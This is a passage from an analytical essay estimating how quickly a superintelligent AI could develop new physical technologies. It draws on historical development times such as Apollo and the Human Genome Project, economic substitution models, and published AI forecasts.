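Bento and Wilson also found no clear sign that formative phases have become shorter over time, even though the world has far more engineers than it had in 1900, and they now have computers. This is only weak evidence that extra thinking doesn't help, because a formative phase ends only when enough people have adopted the product, and better engineering can speed up adoption only so much.

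They attribute the short phases of catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their patents. Their dates fit this explanation well only for catalytic cracking, which went from a pilot plant in 1940 to a commercial plant in 1942. They start counting in 1952 for jet aircraft, with the first jet airliner, and in 1954 for nuclear power. Wartime spending had funded much of the early work on jet engines and reactors by then, so these two phases may be short mainly because engineers had already solved many of the hardest problems.

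### New materials

New materials usually take 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a US government plan. Its example is the lithium-ion battery, which took about 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption. The first of these batteries went on sale in 1991, after about 15 years.

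The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives a similar 15 to 20 years for a new material, and two to five years for a consumer product to go from invention to widespread adoption. The consumer product figure is far below anything Gross and colleagues found, presumably because most new consumer products are variations on old ones.

The government plan attributes long development times partly to slow, repetitive rounds of experiments. According to the plan, simulation could replace some of these rounds, but the software of 2011 wasn't accurate enough. For example, researchers could measure how a material's atoms vibrated over trillionths of a second, but couldn't use this to predict how the material would wear over years. The plan also gives a second cause, which is that materials pass through seven stages from discovery to deployment, often with a different team at each stage and little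 feedback between them. An AI that ran all seven stages could remove this second cause even if experiments took as long as before.

The plan's goal was to at least halve the time, and it quoted a National Research Council report on the hope of reducing it to two or three years. People have occasionally developed materials that quickly without modern computing. Researchers reported a powerful new magnet made of neodymium, iron and boron in 1984, and factories were producing it commercially by 1986. Manufacturers already had a use for it because they wanted to replace magnets that contained cobalt, which had become expensive and hard to get.

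### Where the years went

The steam engine's long formative phase was partly due to a missing idea. Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It wasted most of its heat because it cooled and reheated the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1765 James Watt realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. He worked this out using simple experiments that someone could have done in 1712. A superintelligence might have saved most of those 53 years.

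Watt's engine also needed a cylinder round enough to keep the steam in, and he got a good one only in 1775, after John Wilkinson had invented a more accurate boring machine. Nearly two centuries later, transistor manufacturers lacked a way to make pure enough silicon and germanium, so they had to throw away a large share of their first transistors. The materials engineer Thomas Eagar explains in *The Real Challenge in Materials Engineering* (1987) that large-scale production became practical only after William Pfann of Bell Laboratories found a way to purify both materials by repeatedly melting and freezing them.

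More of the lithium-ion battery's early years went to testing. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1979 and its first sale to 1991. Earlier rechargeable lithium batteries contained lithium metal, which could grow needles during recharging. The needles could cause a short circuit and start a fire. In 1985 Akira Yoshino built a safer battery that used a carbon-based material instead, and Sony sold the first commercial version six years later.

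Faults like these needles appear only after many charges. If charging and discharging a battery takes four hours, 500 cycles take almost three months. In 12 years, engineers could have run about 50 such tests one after another. Nobody knows how many tests had to be done in sequence, but if it was five or ten, they took only about one to two years of the 12.

Cost was the main obstacle for solar power. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and a year later it was powering telephone lines in Georgia with an outdoor panel of them. Satellites carried solar cells from 1958. But Gross and colleagues were studying solar power for the electricity grid, and they date its market introduction in Germany to 1991, so they count 37 years of invention, development and demonstration.

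For nearly all of those 37 years, solar cells worked but cost far too much to compete with power stations. They became cheaper as factories made more of them, as learning curves would predict. A superintelligence could surely have found cheaper ways to make them sooner. But how long development took depends on the goal, since a cell that worked outdoors came about one year after the first good cell, while powering a country took more than half a century.

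### Apollo

Governments have sometimes removed most of the wait for money and customers by giving a project priority. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked the United States to land someone on the Moon before the end of the decade. The landing took place on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years later (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, *Chariots for Apollo*, 1979). A typical technology in Gross and colleagues' study took 18 years to reach its first sale, more than twice as long.

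The space historian John Logsdon, in *Project Apollo*, describes what NASA itself expected at different times.

| Estimate (Logsdon) | Expected date of landing |
|---|---|
| NASA's long-range plan, December 1959 | after 1970 |
| NASA working group, February 1961 | 1968 to 1971 |
| NASA's advice on an accelerated programme, April 1961 | 1967 at the earliest |
| Kennedy's goal, May 1961 | by the end of the decade |

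The landing came about two years after the earliest date NASA had suggested for an accelerated programme, and within the range the working group had given before Kennedy decided. The group's estimate assumed money that President Eisenhower had refused to provide, so the landing might have come much later without Kennedy, or never. His support seems to have allowed the engineers to keep to their schedule, but there is little sign that it made them much faster than they had already thought possible.

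Apollo also started with the science already known. The working group concluded that a safe Moon flight needed no invention or breakthrough. Eagar agrees that the basic knowledge was available in 1960, and contrasts the Moon landing with the search for a cancer cure, where researchers spent huge sums but still lacked fundamental knowledge.

Although the physics of a Moon landing was known, Apollo's engineers needed eight years and a vast amount of testing. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, told Vice President Johnson that a landing would require a rocket about ten times as capable as the best Soviet one. Work on the F-1 engine that powered the Apollo rocket had begun before Kennedy's 1961 speech, and full-scale tests to cure the engine's instability continued until 1966. Known physics therefore does not guarantee a short experimental phase, at least for engineers who think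 at human speed.

NASA shortened the sequence of tests for the Saturn V. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975), von Braun recalls that rocket engineers had learned from hard experience to make only one major change between flights. They had flown the earlier Saturn I four times with only its first stage working before they added a live second stage. In his October 1963 memo, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, George Mueller told NASA's engineers to fly all three stages of the new Saturn V and the spacecraft together on the rocket's first flight. According to an introduction published with the memo, this decision saved at least several months.

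The first Saturn V flight, in November 1967, went well. On the second, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers found the causes from flight data and ground tests, and in December 1968 the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon. The program is a good example of replacing rounds of testing with analysis. It was also a gamble, because if the first rocket had exploded, engineers might have struggled to find which of its many new parts had failed.

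Better thinking could probably have saved time elsewhere. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts, and the program's first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968. Engineers knew that many materials burn fiercely in pure oxygen, which filled the cabin, but they had underestimated the danger.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a success for clever people working on bottlenecks, also began with a method that worked. Biologists had been able to read DNA since the 1970s, but the method was slow and expensive, and many doubted that anyone could read three billion letters on schedule. The chairman of the committee that recommended the project recalled that in 1988 its members weren't sure 99.9% accuracy was possible. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement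 by NHGRI, the US institute that led the work, reports a final accuracy of 99.99%.

The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, after about twelve and a half years instead of the planned 15. Planners had made the deadline two years earlier while the work was under way, as Relias Media's *Feds finish human genetics map early* reported at the time. A few months before that change, a private company, Celera, had announced that it would sequence the genome in three years, so competition may have contributed to the decision. The rough draft was ready in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*.

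Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) attributes the project's early finish partly to a focus on developing better technology. The work was also easier to divide than most experimental phases, because reading one piece of DNA rarely depended on the result of reading another. Twenty centres in six countries could therefore read different pieces at the same time.

The early finish also depended on a definition of "finished" that allowed gaps wherever the technology of the time couldn't read the DNA reliably. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a later fact sheet, puts the share of the genome covered in 2003 at just over 90%. Closing the remaining gaps required new technology, and researchers didn't publish a complete human genome until 2022. That took 19 years, longer than the whole project, although far fewer people were working on it.

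Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the programme that produced the atomic bombs of 1945 are famous because they succeeded. Bento and Wilson mention several efforts to speed up a technology's development that failed in the early 1980s, including those for breeder reactors and synthetic fuels in the United States and very large wind turbines in Germany and the Netherlands. Giving a project priority seems to work best when the science is already known and the remaining work is mostly engineering, but three successes and a handful of failures are too few to establish this firmly.

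### Using the record to forecast

Both studies of development times leave out failures. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded, and Bento and Wilson chose ones that had reached a mass market. This makes development look faster than it was. Suppose engineers start ten projects in the same year, five succeed after 20 years, and the other five are still unfinished after 50. A study of the successes would report an average of 20 years, but the average for all ten is at least 35. Neither study includes fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s.

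The same problem makes recent technologies look especially fast. An invention from 1990 that needed 40 years to succeed couldn't count as a success in a study published in 2018. Gross and colleagues list 24 years for LED light bulbs but say the bulbs had not yet come into widespread use, so the true figure is higher.

The results also depend enormously on when the counting starts and stops. Five technologies appear in both studies.

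| Technology | Invention to widespread use (Gross and colleagues) | Formative phase, main estimate (Bento and Wilson) | Formative phase, longest estimate (Bento and Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69 years | 23 years | 82 years |
| Wind power | 40 years | 15 years | 115 years |
| Nuclear power | 39 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 32 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| Mobile phones | 29 years | 14 years | 55 years |

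Wind power took 15, 40 or 115 years to develop, depending on how development time is measured. The longest figure counts from a turbine built in 1887, and the shortest from regular production in Denmark 90 years later. In *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2014) cite research on 30 American products that took an average of about 30 years to go from invention to first sale, and another 14 for sales to take off.

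With so many figures available, each side can pick the comparison that suits it. Denain and Ho call this "reference class tennis". Fionn Rogan, an energy researcher at University College Cork, still finds the averages useful for correcting optimism. Some of his university's engineering students guess that a new way of generating electricity would take eight to ten years to reach a fifth of the market, whereas past ones took about 45 years. But he warns that the averages aren't infallible predictors, and Bento and Wilson say that their method can't be used to analyse future technologies.

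A deeper problem for forecasts about superintelligence is that everyone in the historical record thought at human speed, so the record can't show directly what faster thinking would do. Two technologies that each took 20 years would look identical in either of the two studies, even if one needed 19 years of thinking and one year of tests that had to happen in sequence, while the other needed one year of thinking and 19 years of such tests. An AI that thought a hundred times faster but could not shorten the tests would develop the first in about 14 months and the second in about 19 years.

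Apollo had more money and more engineers than other projects, but its engineers didn't think any faster, so it doesn't show how much faster thinking would shorten development. Computers don't show this either, because they sped up calculation but people still had to decide what to calculate and what to build.

However, past development times do set an upper limit on how long the necessary experiments take. If people developed something in five years, the tests that had to happen in sequence took at most five years, and probably much less, since people also had to think, sleep and raise money. LCD televisions and compact fluorescent bulbs both went from invention to first sale in five years, and neodymium magnets went from publication to production in two. A superintelligence with the same starting knowledge and equipment should have been able to match those times. History sets no such limit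 for technologies that nobody has finished yet, such as molecular manufacturing.

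## Estimating development times under superintelligence

If people would need 22 years to develop a technology, a forecaster can estimate how long a superintelligence would need by dividing those years into thinking and everything else. Call the share spent on thinking c, and suppose that thought becomes s times as fast. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − c) + c/s

With c = 0.7 and s = 1,000, the 15.4 years of thinking shrink to less than six days. The project still takes about 6.6 years because the rest of the work doesn't speed up. An AI that thought only 100 times as fast as people would finish less than two months later.

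The 22 years are the average formative phase of past energy technologies, which includes years of slow sales, and the 70% is only a guess. But speeding up that 70% soon stops helping, and the result then depends mainly on whether the other 6.6 years can shrink too. If they become x times shorter, the project takes (1 − c)/x + c/s of the original time, which is about 8 months for x = 10.

| Share of time spent on thinking | Rest unchanged | Rest 3 times shorter | Rest 10 times shorter | Rest 30 times shorter |
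|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 3.7 years | 13 months | 4.5 months |
| 70% | 6.6 years | 2.2 years | 8 months | 2.8 months |
| 90% | 2.2 years | 9 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |

If thinking accounts for 70% of development time, the AI would have to shorten everything else by a factor of 3.3 to finish in two years, or by a factor of 6.7 to finish in one.

Factors of that size seem possible for some projects. GPT-5's six-month protein project needed a little over five days of incubation, analysis and design, about 35 times less. For Moderna's vaccine, deliberately infecting volunteers would have cut 342 days to 83, a factor of about four. The two trials testing whether rentosertib works treat patients for about a seventh of the time between the drug's first trial and its likely approval. These factors assume ample equipment and almost perfect organisation, but they leave out any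 time a better designer could save by needing fewer rounds of experiments.

A single test that nobody can shorten limits how much faster a project can go. Suppose that one of the 6.6 years is an endurance test of this kind. If the other 5.6 years become ten times shorter, the project takes about 19 months, instead of the 8 months it would take if the whole project became ten times shorter.

### When thinking can replace experiments

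The formula treats thinking and testing as separate jobs, although a better thinker may need fewer tests. Economists have a more flexible formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation, with both equal to 1 today. The speed of research, compared with today's, is then

[c × T^ρ + (1 − c) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

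Here c is the weight of thinking, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1 and the amount of experimentation stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can't make research faster than (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's speed. With equal weights, this cap is 2 times today's speed at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. At σ = 1 there is no cap.

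The earlier formula is a special case of this one, with an elasticity of 0.5. Anyone who uses it is therefore making an assumption about how well thinking can replace experiments.

| Elasticity | Cap with equal weights | Cap with 70% weight on thinking | Time for the 22-year project at the second cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.3 times | 6.6 years |
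| 0.7 | 5 times | 17 times | 16 months |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 123 times | 2 months |
| 0.9 | 512 times | about 51,000 times | 4 hours |

The formula fails in the last row because it accounts for the amount of experimentation but includes no minimum time for any single experiment. It therefore implies that a 22-year project could finish before one batch of cells has grown. For high elasticities, the serial time of the tests is a better guide than the formula.

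Most measured elasticities are fairly low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that supports an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. But these figures describe how easily businesses replace workers with machines and other capital. Nobody has a good estimate of how easily researchers could replace experiments with thought.

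The LessWrong essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is probably higher in AI research, where the experiments run on computers. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while advanced AI could multiply the supply of thinking by many orders of magnitude. Their data also come from businesses hiring more workers, which is weak evidence about the effect of smarter ones. In a survey cited by the essay, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

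The elasticity also depends on how much time there is to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce produces little more at first, because the new workers share the old machines. Over the years, managers find methods that suit the larger workforce, and long-run estimates of the elasticity do tend to be higher. AIs that think quickly might find such methods in days or weeks. According to the essay, the elasticity in AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap with equal weights at 32 times or more.

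Part of this argument applies to physical technology, since a superintelligence could also reorganise a chemistry laboratory or choose the route that needs the fewest tests. But one of the essay's main reasons is that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI experiments, and that doesn't apply to physical technology, because inventing a better battery doesn't make battery tests any quicker.

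A commenter on the essay raised a problem with the starting point. Suppose an AI company had all its present computers but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than the company's real employees. One could apply the formula in the same way and conclude that billions of superintelligences would do research only about four times as fast as Bob alone. That is absurd, because the company's real employees already work far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The cap therefore depends on whether thinking or experimentation is scarcer at the start, which the assumption of equal weights does not reflect.

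### Weak links

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, people and machines carry out many tasks, all of them essential, and the tasks that improve most slowly are weak links that hold back the rest. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3, they calculate that total output would rise by just 18% if AI became infinitely productive at all the work people can do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and would more than triple with 0.75.

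The history of computers partly supports this view. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of income that American businesses pay for computing equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so abundant that more of it added less value, as we would expect with an elasticity below 1.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth, which reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the past pace of automation. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, and so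 predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another economic model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. But an economy's weak links are a poor guide to a single project's. Jones and Tonetti mention kindergarten teaching and dementia care as work that people may keep doing for decades, and neither would delay a new battery. In their model, research uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so every weak link in the economy also slows research. A real project would have far fewer weak links, although one might be a test that takes a year.

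Their historical estimates are also fragile. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over and when. On that basis, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

They find that better machines raised productivity mainly by taking over more tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. A superintelligence that left testing to people would presumably be limited in the same way, so automating the laboratory may matter more than thinking faster.

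The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) make a more generous assumption in *AI in Science*. They divide research into finding a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. If ideas become ten times more productive, so does science as a whole, even if testing stays the same. This is like an elasticity of 1, although they warn that any stage can become a bottleneck. They also expect human judgement to remain necessary for perhaps a decade, so their model isn't meant to describe superintelligence.

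### What forecasters expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years, and he gives unusually detailed reasons for this forecast.

Amodei asks how much more intelligence helps when other things are scarce, as an air force without enough planes might ask how much more pilots would help. He thinks it helps a lot in biology because roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known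 about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed. This is because he expects a fixed delay. Experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers have to repeat some steps because they can't deduce the results. If that delay were three years, AIs could make almost no progress in the first year, but enormous progress in the seven years after the delay. AIs could also eventually shorten the delay, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

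A fixed delay of this kind would be a serious problem for Cotra's forecast of a year or two, although Amodei was writing about biology rather than spacecraft or nanotechnology. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist's reply, predicts slower progress than Amodei does because laws and institutions will hold it back more. These constraints are a good reason to expect later cures, but they are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do without them.

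In their forecast for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate a similar speed using a different method. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, because good ideas become harder to find and each researcher gets less done when more work in parallel. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

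The extra factor of ten is the weakest part of the calculation because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking and experimentation have equal weights, experimentation stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below about 0.77, no amount of thinking by AIs would produce a tenfold speed-up. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect experimentation to grow, first because people would move into laboratory work and later because robots would take it over. AIs could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best experiments.

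They also point out that slow progress in some fields needn't prevent fast progress overall. Even if medicine stood still, the world might get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This argument works for a forecast about technology in general, but not for one about a particular machine, because progress in mathematics can't make up for a bearing that wears out.

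Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, and call it a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to their original essay, argues that a new AI ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, changed how their employees work and dealt with regulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that there are strict speed limits.

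Whichever side is right about offices and hospitals, these delays mostly come after a technology works. A superintelligence with its own laboratory wouldn't have to wait for other companies to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is meaningful or possible, so they do not forecast how fast it would develop technology if it existed.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take superintelligence seriously but do not estimate development times. They note that chipmakers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the same pace. A company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours or weeks, so they think automation could easily outpace the growing difficulty of research. They apply this argument only to the cognitive part of the work. AI might propose new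 physical laws at digital speed, but would still have to confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and moving machinery.

They also consider it uncertain whether a superintelligence could ever rearrange matter freely with nanobots or enclose a star in solar collectors. The report defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. If the task is a research project that includes experiments, a tenfold speed-up is part of the definition and can't count as a finding.

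In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) leave the question even more open. The group includes senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. But they also write that even AIs generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Even in AI research, where training a model can take three months or more, they found no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow progress.

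None of these forecasters measured how far testing could shrink. The tenfold figures from Amodei and from MacAskill and Moorhouse both rest on a judgement about experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Denain and Ho propose replacing such general judgements with estimates for specific technologies. A researcher would first choose a technology and define it precisely. One of their examples is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researcher would then state assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies run, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what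 resources they would need.

Denain and Ho argue that economists' work on growth is a poor substitute for estimating development times. Even if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we couldn't tell from that figure alone whether anyone could upload a brain or settle another star system. Full automation could even make measured growth fall while the world changed dramatically. Exploratory engineering comes closer to such an estimate. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, combined a probe design from the 1980s with a method for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Apart from Binder's work on a solar power system, though, such work lacks an explicit assumption about who does the engineering.

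To the objection that the future is too uncertain for this approach to be useful, Denain and Ho reply that Tsiolkovsky foresaw space rockets and Clarke foresaw communications satellites, and that futurists in general have a better record than people think. They also say the task is easier than ordinary forecasting because it mainly requires finding a plausible path to a technology, not predicting exactly when it will arrive. But the last step of their method is to estimate how long development would take, and exploratory engineering is a poor guide to timing.

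Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by saying that researchers can start with expert-level AIs. Economists already do this when they estimate that human-level AI could raise growth above 30% a year. The result gives an upper limit on the time a superintelligence would need, but no lower limit. If expert-level AIs would need 20 years, for example, a superintelligence might need less than five.

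The shares of thinking and testing in past projects would be a poor basis for such a study, because they describe how people worked. It would be better to list the physical steps directly. If thinking takes almost no time, development takes roughly

B + n × d + L

where B is the time needed to build the equipment, n is the number of test rounds that must happen one after another, d is the average length of a round, and L is the length of the final reliability test.

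If the equipment takes six months and the final test takes three, a two-year deadline leaves 15 months for everything in between. That is enough time for about 450 rounds of a day each, 65 rounds of a week or 15 rounds of a month. For a technology with week-long tests, a two-year forecast is therefore correct only if a superintelligence would need no more than about 65 rounds, which is a claim engineers could check.

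The number of rounds is probably the hardest part to estimate, so a range is more honest than a single figure. Suppose a forecaster thinks that people would need between 10 and 1,000 week-long rounds, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 100 rounds is as likely as 100 to 1,000. The chance that 65 rounds are enough is then about 41%. If a superintelligence needed only a tenth as many rounds as people in every case, the chance would rise to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but in this example the chance depends heavily on whether better thinking removes rounds or only the pauses between them.

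Researchers could start measuring this now by giving several generations of AI models the same laboratory, budget and goal, such as a protein that binds a particular target, and counting how many rounds of experiments each model needs. If the number kept falling as the models improved, that would favour the fast forecast. If it levelled off, the remaining rounds might be impossible to remove with more intelligence. The conditions would have to stay the same throughout, unlike in GPT-5's protein project. Varying the laboratory time for a single model would also give a direct estimate of the elasticity between thinking and experiments.

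The other quantities are easier to estimate. Manufacturers know how long they take to deliver a microscope or a furnace, and chemists know how long their reactions run. A study would also need the error rates of the best simulations for the materials involved, which determine which rounds an AI could safely skip. It would also need a list of the faults that take a long time to appear and could force the AI to start again. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect similar information about AI research from companies, including how they divide their spending between human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.

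No molecular manufacturing project has been finished, so nobody can count the rounds one took. But CBN's microscope experiments are producing a record of what its engineers tried, what they predicted and what happened. A forecaster could use that record to estimate how many of the failures a better calculation would have predicted.
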